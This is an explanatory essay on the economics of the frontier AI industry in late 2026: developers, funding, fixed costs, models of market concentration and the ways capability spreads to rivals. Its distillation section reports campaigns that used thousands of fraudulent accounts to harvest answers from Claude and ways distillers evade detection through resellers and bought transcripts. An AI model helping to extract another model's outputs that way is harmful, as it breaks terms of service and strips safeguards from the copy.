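# How the frontier AI industry could change: consolidation, collapse, stable competition and new developer practice

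## Who builds frontier AI, and four ways the industry could change

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. At the end of 2026 these include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, which write text and computer code, answer questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near that level. Few companies do this because it takes very large sums of money and scarce chips. Rivals usually match a leading model within months, so a developer that stops spending soon falls behind.

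The industry could change in four ways. It could consolidate, with developers merging or dropping out until very few remain. It could collapse, with funding or revenue falling so far that developers or their suppliers cannot pay what they owe. It could settle into stable competition, with several companies staying close to one another for years while covering their costs. Developers could also change their practice, including how they train, test, use and release their models and what they disclose about them. A market can go through more than one of these changes, and developer practice can change under any of the other three.

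### How developers make and sell a model

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text as tokens, pieces of about three quarters of an English word each, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Numbers called weights determine these probabilities. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). At the start of training, the weights are close to random. The computer runs the function on a stretch of text, compares the prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The developer then trains the model further on narrower material, such as good example answers and problems with checkable solutions, so that it follows instructions and handles particular kinds of work. Economists often call the result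 a "foundation model" because one costly model can serve many purposes. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) lists copyediting, coding and customer service among these purposes.

The whole computation is called a training run, and the processing power it uses is called compute. Most compute comes from AI chips, which do huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. Nvidia sells the best-known ones, and Google and Amazon design their own. A training run needs thousands of chips working as one machine, so developers put them in data centres with fast connections, cooling and a large electricity supply. *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of Korinek and Vipra's work from the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), estimates that the first and largest stage of training a frontier model already cost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2024.

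Once training ends, the developer copies the weights onto other chips and runs the model for customers, which is called inference. A single answer uses very little compute compared with the training run, but every token uses some, so serving a popular model takes a lot. Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3, stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling the model because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, as Krywko reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026).

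Developers sell inference in several ways. Individuals mostly pay a flat monthly fee, which is $20 for Anthropic's basic paid plan. Programmers and businesses more often pay by the token through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to the model and receive text back. The API is Anthropic's largest source of revenue, according to the investment blog InterCapital. Large customers can also reserve capacity at a fixed rate.

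Many businesses buy models through a cloud provider, a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft that rents out computing over the internet. The customer pays the cloud provider, which keeps a fee and passes the rest to the AI developer. Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), gives the example of a $100 sale from which the cloud provider keeps $20. Anthropic records $100 of revenue and $20 of expense, while OpenAI, on certain partner sales, records $80 of revenue. Anthropic therefore reports more revenue, although each company keeps $80.

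Between January and September 2026, Anthropic earned roughly 44% of its revenue from customers who bought Claude through a cloud provider, as Lichtenberg reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (2026). A source familiar with the company's finances told Axios that counting only Anthropic's own share of those sales would lower its revenue by 6 to 10%. Together, the two figures suggest that cloud providers keep very roughly 14 to 23 cents of each dollar of Claude they sell, so the $20 in the example is about right.

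Some developers also publish their models' weights. Anyone with enough chips can download, run and alter these open-weight models, and the developer cannot take them back. Customers can use a closed model only on computers that the developer or its partners run. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserved the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Few releases include all of these. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the description of its data that the standard definition of open source requires.

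Giving away such an expensive product can make commercial sense. Moonshot was short of chips, and publishing K3's weights would let other companies run the model on their own chips. According to Korinek and Vipra, Meta released its Llama models because free models did not undercut its main business, advertising, and because it had started too late to sell a model that was clearly below the frontier.

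### The developers in December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have no older business to fund them, so all their money comes from customers and investors. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. At the listing, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting stock. Control rests with a trust and the co-founders, under an arrangement the company calls novel. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally.

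OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. That nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business (OpenAI, *Built to benefit everyone*). The foundation's interests in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes (*OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). Outside investors still supply part of the money. In November 2026, OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026).

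Google, Meta and Amazon can pay for AI research out of advertising, shopping and cloud computing. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, owns the former xAI, which Musk founded in March 2023 and which reached third place in a widely used ranking of models within 17 months. In May 2026, SpaceX filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public. Its AI division makes the Grok models, but it also takes in billions by renting computing power to Google and Anthropic, as Lange reported in *SpaceX Built an AI Business. Its Best Customers Are Grok's Competitors* (2026).

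The main Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their strongest models. The French company Mistral AI has released open-weight models since 2023. A Swiss public consortium has gone further and released the weights, data and training code for a national model that it trained on public supercomputers.

| Developer (models) | Who owns or controls it | What pays for its research | Are its best models open-weight? |
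|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | Public company; a trust and the co-founders hold control | Model sales, investors | No |
| OpenAI (GPT) | OpenAI Foundation controls; Microsoft and others hold stakes | Model sales, investors | No |
| Google (Gemini) | Alphabet | Advertising, cloud | No |
| Meta (Llama, Muse) | Public company; Mark Zuckerberg holds control | Advertising | In part |
| SpaceX (Grok) | SpaceX, under Elon Musk | Parent company, compute rentals, subscriptions | No |
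| Amazon (Nova, Ergo) | Public company | Cloud, retail | Ergo yes, Nova no |
| Moonshot AI, China (Kimi) | Founders and investors | Model sales, investors | Yes |
| Alibaba, China (Qwen) | Public company | Online retail, cloud | Many are |
| DeepSeek, China (DeepSeek) | Private; grew out of a hedge fund | Backers, model sales | Yes |
| Zhipu, China (GLM) | Public company | Model sales, investors | Yes |
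| Mistral AI, France (Mistral) | Founders and investors | Model sales, investors | Some are |

Not every company in the table is at the frontier. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, counted four substantive sellers of closed models in its review of 2025, and many developers of open ones. In the index that Mozilla used on 1 September 2026, closed models took the first four places and open-weight models the next four.

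The companies in the table are also tied to one another. Amazon and Google rent chips to Anthropic, resell Claude for a fee and together own more than a quarter of the company. They also sell rival models to many of the same customers. Anthropic told investors that its cloud partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and warned that they might put their own need for compute ahead of Anthropic's.

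### Recognising the four patterns

An outsider can tell the patterns apart by watching how many independent developers are close to the leader, whether they cover their costs, whether they honour their contracts, and what they release.

Deciding which developers to count as competitors requires a measure of how close they are, usually capability lag, the number of months between a leading model reaching a level of performance and a rival reaching it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a public index and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. By this method, on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. A six-month cut-off includes both, though Ergo qualifies by less than a week, while a three-month cut-off excludes both,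 with Kimi missing it by about two days. The choice of index also matters, since Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average lag of open-weight models in 2026 at four months. A count of competitors therefore means little without a stated cut-off and index. Six months is a reasonable default because it allows for a late release without including companies that have dropped out of contention.

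The comparison must also be with the current leader. Korinek and Vipra found in November 2024 that 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4, which had been well ahead of the field a year earlier. That was a real change, but GPT-4 was by then twenty months old, and passing it did not put a company at the frontier. The small gap between the top models was a better sign of close competition. On a ranking built from users' votes between pairs of answers, the leading model had only a 57.7% chance of beating the fourth.

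Two developers count as one if the same owner can direct both. Anthropic counts as independent of Amazon and Google because their shares in it carry no vote, although its reliance on their chips also gives them influence over it.

Costs are harder to see from outside. The fair test is whether revenue from customers covers training as well as inference, but few developers publish enough to apply it. Anthropic now has to publish accounts, though they need careful reading. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), found a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026 alongside a "loss" of about $80 billion. The loss arose because a rising share price forced the company to revalue notes that convert into shares. Alphabet can fund Gemini from advertising indefinitely, even if Gemini loses money. For OpenAI, the public mostly has press reports of annualised revenue, which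 is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) put it at about $50 billion at the end of November.

The most important contracts are compute commitments, which are promises to pay for computing capacity in later years. Mowshowitz estimates Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion, and Anthropic must pay the largest ones whether or not it uses the capacity. Missed payments and forced renegotiations usually become public because the other party has its own shareholders and lenders.

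With these measures the four patterns become fairly definite.

**Consolidation** is a lasting fall in the number of independent developers within the cut-off. It can happen without a merger if a developer stops training large models, or if one company pulls so far ahead that no other stays within six months of it.

**Collapse** means frontier developers or their suppliers fail to meet their obligations because funding or revenue has dried up. Even a steep drop in share prices does not count if these companies all still pay their bills.

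**Stable competition** requires at least three independent developers to stay within the cut-off for several years and to cover their costs. Rich parent companies or patient investors can keep loss-making developers competing for a long time, but that competition isn't stable because it depends on their willingness to keep funding the losses.

**A change in developer practice** is a change in what companies release or how they produce it. A developer might stop publishing weights, keep its best model for its own staff, or give outside testers access. It might rely on distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Some changes have legal effects. Certain laws apply only above a set amount of training computation, called a compute threshold, so a developer that reaches the same capability with less may fall outside them.

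The patterns can overlap or follow one another, as a hypothetical example shows. Six independent developers start within six months of the leader. In the first year prices fall, and one developer, which signed its compute commitments when it expected faster growth, misses a payment to its data-centre operator. The operator had borrowed against the contract, so it defaults too. This is a contained collapse. In the second year a surviving developer buys the failed one's weights and hires its researchers, while another stops training and builds products on a rival's model. The industry has now consolidated from six developers to four. The four stay close for five years and fund themselves from customer revenue, which is stable competition. Developer practice also changes during this period. One of the four, short of chips, publishes its weights so that others will run its model for it. The leader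 begins to hold back its best model for months at a time, and because public indices score only released models, its rivals look closer to it than they are.

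## Why high fixed costs favour a small number of developers

A developer pays for a training run once, however many people later use the model. This makes training a fixed cost, which is a cost that does not change with sales. Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. For a language model, that is the cost of the chip time and electricity used to generate one more answer.

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and $5 in inference per million tokens sold. A developer that sells 100 trillion tokens must recover $10 of development cost per million, so its average cost is $15 per million. A rival with an equally good model and ten times the sales needs to recover only $1 per million, so its average cost is $6. At a price of $10 per million, the larger developer makes a profit and the smaller one doesn't recover its development cost.

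This advantage of size is an economy of scale. Developers also have economies of scope, meaning that several products cost less to make together than separately. Korinek and Vipra divide a model's costs into the large fixed cost of training the base model, a much smaller fixed cost of adapting it to each area of use, and a low running cost. Because one base model serves many purposes, the developer spreads its biggest expense over many markets. The running cost is low compared with the fixed costs, but it is still higher than for ordinary software, which costs almost nothing to copy. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens of output from its GPT-4o model, which was close to the estimated cost of producing them.

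A market is a natural monopoly when one company can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more could. Water is the textbook case, because a second set of pipes under the same street would add to the cost without supplying more water. Similarly, two developers that train equally capable models together pay twice for much the same thing. A single developer would avoid the second expense, but customers may not benefit, because a company without rivals can keep the savings and also raise prices.

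### The case for natural monopoly at the frontier

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, while competition behind the frontier would be intense. A company at the frontier needs the largest supply of the newest chips and engineers who know how to train at that scale, both of which are scarce. It also has to work out its own methods, because OpenAI and Google had by then stopped publishing the size and design of their best models. A company that only wants to match an older model can use older chips, train a smaller model and hire from a much larger pool of people. Vipra and Korinek expected a few firms to set the price of the leading models and many others to compete for customers who did not need the best.

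By late 2024, when rivals had caught up with GPT-4, Korinek and Vipra still thought that rising training costs reduce the number of developers a market of a given size can support, but they had become less sure that only a few would remain. Better models also make the market larger, and they did not know whether training costs or the market would grow faster. They suspected that rising costs had already contributed to the 2024 deals in which Microsoft, Amazon and Google absorbed much of the smaller developers Inflection AI, Adept and Character.ai.

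Online platforms are a worrying precedent for AI. Many companies entered those markets and lost money for years, and most of them disappeared, leaving one or a few with large profits. But platforms had strong network effects, since a social network becomes more useful as more people join it. A ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else signs up. Conversations with users provide some training data, but Korinek and Vipra do not consider this the main source of better models. The case for concentration in AI therefore depends much more on costs.

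Vipra and Korinek therefore wanted competition authorities to keep the frontier open to new entrants, and regulators to treat the leading developers somewhat like utilities, requiring them to meet quality standards and give customers equal access. They saw safety arguments both for and against concentration. A developer with few rivals has less reason to rush a model out, but if most of the economy relies on one model, its errors will be widespread.

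### How many firms a market can hold

The argument so far doesn't establish how few developers to expect, but a standard model of competition, which dates back to the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot in 1838, gives a number. In this model, each firm decides how much to sell, taking its rivals' output as given, and the price adjusts until buyers take everything on offer. The model is a reasonable starting point for AI because developers contract for chips long in advance and then have to use that capacity.

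Suppose *n* identical firms each have a fixed cost *F* and a marginal cost *c*. Let *a* be the highest price any buyer would pay and *S* the size of the market. If the firms together sell *Q*, the price is *a* − *Q*/*S*.

1. Each firm expands until one more unit would add no more to revenue than it adds to cost. At that point each sells *S*(*a* − *c*)/(*n* + 1).
2. The price is then above marginal cost by (*a* − *c*)/(*n* + 1), so every additional firm squeezes the margin.
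3. Margin times output gives each firm *S*(*a* − *c*)²/(*n* + 1)² before it pays its fixed cost.
4. New firms enter while this amount exceeds *F* and stop when the two are equal.

Setting them equal and rearranging gives the free-entry formula:

*n* + 1 = (*a* − *c*) × √(*S*/*F*)

With *a* − *c* = 10, *S* = 1 and a fixed cost of 4, the square root is one half, *n* + 1 is 5, and the market supports four firms. Each sells 2 units at a margin of 2 and earns 4, which just covers its fixed cost. If a fifth firm enters, each earns about 2.8 before the fixed cost and so loses money. If the fixed cost is 25 instead, only one firm can survive, and it charges a margin of 5.

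| Market size *S* | Fixed cost *F* | Firms | Price above marginal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 25 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 9 | 1 |

If the market and the fixed cost both quadruple, the number of firms stays the same. If only the market quadruples, the number of firms rises from four to nine rather than sixteen, because margins shrink as more firms compete. For AI, the important things are therefore the ratio of market size to fixed cost and whether that ratio is rising or falling.

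### What it costs to stay at the frontier

Developers rarely publish the cost of a training run, and outside estimates vary with what they include. Estimates for GPT-4 range from about $40 million, which covers only electricity and the share of the chips' working life that the run used up, to more than $100 million, the figure Vipra and Korinek quote. *The Intelligence Consolidation*, by tmychow, uses about $63 million. The most expensive run has since become roughly ten times as costly, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026. That puts it in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

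Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a growth rate of 3.5 times a year for the cost of a frontier training run. The compute in such a run has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the performance a dollar buys in chips has grown about 1.5 times a year since 2023. Dividing the first rate by the second gives roughly the same growth in cost. Poleg's chart shows slower growth, with costs rising tenfold in a little over three years, or about doubling each year. The database may be missing some of the most expensive recent runs, since developers now disclose so little about them.

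*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, by Matsuoka (2026) of the Japanese research institute RIKEN, starts from a higher estimate of roughly $1.5 billion for a frontier run in 2026. It projects a cost of $18 billion to $38 billion by 2030. The projection assumes that compute per run grows 2.5-fold each year, or about 39-fold in four years. If the cost of each calculation falls by 25% a year, a run would cost about $18 billion in 2030. If a shortage of memory chips limits that fall to 10% a year, it would cost about $38 billion.

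Matsuoka assumes that compute grows at half the rate Epoch AI measures. If costs instead grew by a factor of 3.5 each year from the same starting point, a single training run would cost more than $200 billion in 2030, and it is hard to see who would fund several runs at that price.

All these figures cover only the final run, which produces the released model. Before it, a developer runs smaller experiments, generates training data, tests ideas that fail and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much this earlier work adds to the cost. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), had disclosed their research spending on compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu estimated the computation behind each company's released models and converted it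 to dollars, using a range of chip rental prices and assumptions about how busy the chips were. They compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

| Developer | Yearly R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

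The error bars are wide, and MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its video models. Still, the final run was a small part of the total cost at three very different companies. A frontier developer's fixed cost may be five to ten times the figure usually quoted for a model. In the formula, a tenfold increase in *F* divides *n* + 1 by about three, so using the higher figure gives considerably fewer developers.

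A developer also has to keep paying for new models. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of obtaining a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. A model that commands a high price today will face much cheaper equivalents within a year, so its developer has to recover the investment quickly and start on the next model. The market must therefore support a research budget every year. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, nearly as much as its revenue of about $4.5 billion, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI.

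Spending has risen steeply since then. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and related infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023. Epoch AI also reported that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. These totals include inference, so they overstate the fixed cost, but they roughly indicate the spending a new entrant would have to compete with.

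### Why a larger market may not help

Revenue has been rising about as fast as training costs. Epoch AI estimated in August 2026 that frontier AI revenue was growing by a factor of three to four a year, compared with 3.5 for the cost of a training run. If revenue is a fair proxy for *S*, the ratio in the formula has hardly changed, so the number of firms should hardly change either.

That balance could easily break. In the four-firm example, if revenue growth slowed to a doubling each year while fixed costs kept growing 3.5-fold, the market would have room for two firms after one year and one firm after two. In practice developers would cut their spending before then. The formula cannot describe this because it treats *F* as a cost that technology imposes, whereas developers choose how large a training run to buy.

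*Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), by the British economist John Sutton, distinguishes two kinds of sunk cost, which is a cost that a firm cannot recover by leaving the market. Some sunk costs, such as that of building a plant of workable size, are about the same for every firm. Where these are the main sunk costs, a larger market holds more firms. Others are endogenous, meaning that firms decide how much to spend on research or advertising to make their product more attractive. When the market grows, a better product becomes worth more, so each firm spends more to keep up with the rest. The extra spending uses up the revenue that would have supported new entrants, so the market need not hold more firms as it grows.

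A simple version of Sutton's model shows how market size drops out. Suppose that buyers spend a total of *S* and choose the best quality for their money, and that raising quality by 1% raises a firm's fixed cost by *g*%. With *n* equal firms, each earns *S*/*n*² before fixed costs. A firm that improves its quality by 1% while the others stand still gains 1% of 2*S*(*n* − 1)²/*n*³, and the improvement costs it 1% of *gF*. Firms keep improving until the gain equals the cost, and they keep entering until *F* equals *S*/*n*². Putting the two conditions together cancels *S*:

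(*n* − 1)²/*n* = *g*/2

If *g* is 1, the market supports two firms. If *g* is 4.5, which makes quality much more expensive to improve, it supports four. In both cases, doubling the size of the market doubles what each firm spends but doesn't change the number of firms.

High fixed costs seem to have reduced the number of leading chip manufacturers. tmychow notes that 26 companies could make chips at the leading standard of the early 2000s, but only three could at the 2020 standard. Demand for chips grew enormously in those years, but so did the cost of a leading factory, which is now $20 billion or more.

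Whether AI goes the same way depends on how much more buyers will pay for a better model. Each equal step in capability has so far multiplied the compute required. That alone would make *g* high and leave room for several developers. If each step also multiplies what the model is worth to customers, *g* is lower and the market can support fewer developers. tmychow expects this if the returns to scale continue. Matsuoka expects most customers to find cheaper models good enough for routine work, so only a minority will pay for frontier models. That would weaken the pressure to spend more, but also leave frontier developers with a smaller market to recover their costs from. In either case, the AI industry's total revenue is a poor guide to how many frontier developers it can support.

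### What keeps more developers in the market

Both models assume that customers care only about price and quality. Real products differ in other ways, which softens competition. If a rival's sales push down a firm's price only half as much as the firm's own sales do, a market with a fixed cost of 4 supports seven firms instead of four.

tmychow looked for such differences in data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, and found some. In early 2025 Claude led in programming, one of Google's Gemini models in translation and legal work, and DeepSeek in finance. The leads did not last, however. A model stayed among the five most used for just over six weeks on average, and half of them for three weeks or less. Customers who can change models with a line of code seem to follow performance, and general improvements in performance come from compute. Consumers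 are more loyal, but tmychow thinks this makes concentration more likely, since most people settle on one chatbot as they do on one search engine.

Investors who accept losses matter more at present. In the example above, a fifth firm made all five unprofitable, but all five could continue as long as investors covered their losses. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts that put its 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. Investors can also pay for new firms to enter. Korinek and Vipra concluded from xAI's quick rise to third place that the frontier was open to anyone willing to spend enough. Chips were available too, since Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

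Imitation lowers fixed costs for every developer except the leader. A follower can skip experiments that others have already paid for, or train on a stronger model's outputs, which in principle reduces its largest cost, experiments. If this saved followers a lot, final training runs should take up a larger share of their research spending than of OpenAI's. Denain and Wu found this at MiniMax but not clearly at Z.ai, and three companies are too few to settle it. Epoch AI points out that both Chinese developers still spend far more on experiments than on final runs, so copying seems to reduce followers' costs without changing what they spend most of their money on.

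*The Intelligence Consolidation* considers these objections but concludes that concentration is more likely. It argues that if more compute keeps producing better models, pooling compute makes sense, yet the same investors keep funding separate laboratories. The venture capital firm Sequoia had backed seven. tmychow estimated that a frontier run in 2028 would cost about $19 billion, 300 times what was spent on GPT-4, and would need a data centre costing $152 billion to $304 billion. Even the cheaper data centre would have used up Microsoft's cash and a full year of its free cash flow. On this view, only a few developers can reach that scale, and most of the investments will be worth nothing.

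The estimate is probably too high for a run of that size. It leaves out chip improvements on the grounds that they would not change the conclusion, but at Epoch AI's rate of 1.5 times a year, three years of improvement would cut the $19 billion to less than $6 billion. The essay also expects the money to come mainly from the large technology companies, but customers now supply much more of it. Williams (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $16.8 billion in the third, and that it made its first operating profit in the second. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in compute.

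None of this refutes the argument for pooling, and neither does the investors' behaviour. A fund that cannot tell which developer will win may sensibly back seven if one success would pay for six failures, so its portfolio is weak evidence of how many developers it expects to survive. The funding does keep more developers training models for now, and it raises the amount each must spend to keep up with the others.

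## How capability spreads from the leader to its rivals

Rivals can build on open weights, train on a stronger model's answers, read published research, hire people who did the work elsewhere and rent the same chips, so they rarely have to reproduce a leading model's capabilities from scratch. A leader can close some of these channels much more easily than others.

### Open weights

A company that downloads an open-weight model gets all of the model's abilities the same day. It can train the model further for its own purposes and skip the huge first stage of training. But without the training data and the full method, it would struggle to produce the next model. Matsuoka estimates that a frontier run costs about 40 times as much as reaching the previous frontier through further training and distillation on an open model. With a frontier run at $1.5 billion, the cheaper route costs a little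 under $40 million. Matsuoka expects that cost to fall towards $5 million by 2030, partly because each new open release gives everyone a better starting point.

The strongest models are closed, so open weights mostly help followers and newcomers catch up with one another. Only the developer can stop capability from spreading this way, and only before it releases the weights. In August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 to finish safety work, as Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. It still let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Epoch AI counted GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model by mid-October, so the delay seems to have lasted two months at most.

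### Distillation

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it many questions and tasks, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Answers that show the reasoning step by step are the most useful, because the weaker model can learn how to reach a result as well as the result itself. The method transfers particular skills, such as coding or using software tools, and works best when the model being trained is already fairly capable.

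Distillation can also start quickly. The Chinese developer MiniMax moved almost half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release, according to Anthropic's February 2026 post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. In the post, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, VentureBeat reported, and Anthropic noticed its activity before MiniMax had released the model it was training. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee that month, according to Just Security.

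Anthropic later reported larger numbers. It told the Senate that Alibaba had collected 28.8 million exchanges between April and June (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*). In September it accused seven Chinese developers of distilling Claude and put one Alibaba campaign at 151 million exchanges (ClawBeat, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*, 2026).

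The same month, three US security agencies made a much stronger claim. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, names six companies and describes distillation as the core of how they develop models. The published evidence doesn't establish that distillation is so central. The agencies count the extracted text in billions of tokens, while the first stage of training takes trillions. A few billion well-chosen tokens could still matter a lot in the later stages, but nobody has published a measurement of how much weaker the Chinese models would be without them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also notes that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector.

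Some of the agencies' dates are also odd. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but according to Epoch AI's data, those models came out in August and September 2025. They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out around 9 June 2026, and Moonshot had unveiled K3 by 18 July. If the agencies are right, Moonshot collected the data and trained K3 on it in less than six weeks, so it could have used the data only in a late stage of training.

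The agencies want developers to watch for unusual accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altering answers is risky, since a developer that suspects the wrong customer is selling that customer deliberately worse answers. Distillers get around such defences by spreading requests over many cloud providers and resellers, and they can also buy other people's conversations with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes these purchases as much harder to stop than direct attacks. The developer sees only an ordinary customer, who later sells the transcript.

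People also disagree about whether distillation is wrong at all. Anthropic calls it legitimate when developers use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, but objects to fake accounts, broken terms of service and the loss of safeguards in the copy. Fortune (2026) asked where the offence ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic's position is awkward because it agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had taken from pirate libraries. China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

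Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seemed much less concerned. In a podcast interview on 28 July 2026, he said that distillation was not among his ten biggest worries, according to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. He would prefer that rivals didn't do it, but he expected a modest profit on trillions of dollars of inference revenue to pay for training. He added that he might be too confident about OpenAI's progress.

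Altman's answer depends on OpenAI becoming enormous. A 5% profit on $1 trillion of revenue is $50 billion, about what OpenAI committed to compute for 2026. At its November revenue pace of about $50 billion a year, a 5% profit would be $2.5 billion. Until its revenue is many times larger, OpenAI needs a higher margin to pay for training, and cheap copies make that margin harder to keep.

### Methods, people and chips

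Published research gives rivals ideas that they still have to implement and test. Z.ai built GLM-5.2 with a modified version of DeepSeek's sparse attention, which saves computation by having the model consult only part of the earlier text at each step. This made longer inputs practical, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Although Z.ai is an open-weight developer, it did not disclose the training data or the methods specific to GLM-5.2.

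Secrecy slows the spread of capability but doesn't stop it, because rivals also learn from seeing that something works. In September 2024 OpenAI released a model trained to reason at length before answering, but didn't publish the method. DeepSeek's R1 reached the same level 130 days later, by Raschka's measure. Kimi K3 needed less of a breakthrough. Interconnects attributes its strength to good execution in known areas such as data, algorithms and training tasks. It estimates that K3 cut the gap to roughly three to five months, from an earlier figure of six to nine that was debated.

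Researchers who change companies take unpublished knowledge with them, including which experiments failed. Former Meta and Google researchers founded Mistral in 2023, and SemiAnalysis calls the departures from Meta's research group an "exodus". In 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer design behind modern language models, left Google for OpenAI, according to the website Corsummit. Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring him back 22 months earlier. The new employer benefits almost at once, though the knowledge soon goes out of date. To keep people and knowledge from leaving, companies can offer more pay or sue over stolen files, but California, where many of the American AI developers are based, does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor.

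Shared suppliers give rivals the computing power to use this knowledge. According to Matsuoka, SpaceX leased Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 200,000 AI chips, for about $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic got this capacity without waiting to build it, even though SpaceX owns a competing model. This channel can be blocked if chips are scarce, if a supplier wants them for itself, or if export controls limit what a country can buy, as they do for China. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Chinese developers have still stayed within months of the leaders, which suggests that the other channels partly make up for having less compute.

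### Measuring the lag

How far a model lags behind its rivals can depend on the test. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind the best closed models on a general index. It was about five months behind on the UK government's short cybersecurity tasks, and on a long simulated attack it did worse than a closed model seven months older.

Raschka's lag figures of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 for Amazon's Ergo come from a general index built to compare models over time. Kimi scored 337 and Ergo 323, while the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag depends on the measurement date. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grew to 93 days by 3 December only because no better open model had appeared. Raschka also notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true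 lag is at least as long as published, and outsiders can't tell how much longer.

Epoch AI compares models' cybersecurity capabilities on a version of its general index that uses only cyber tests. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months, which is the result of counting back from October. The lag would be about four to five months if counted from August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

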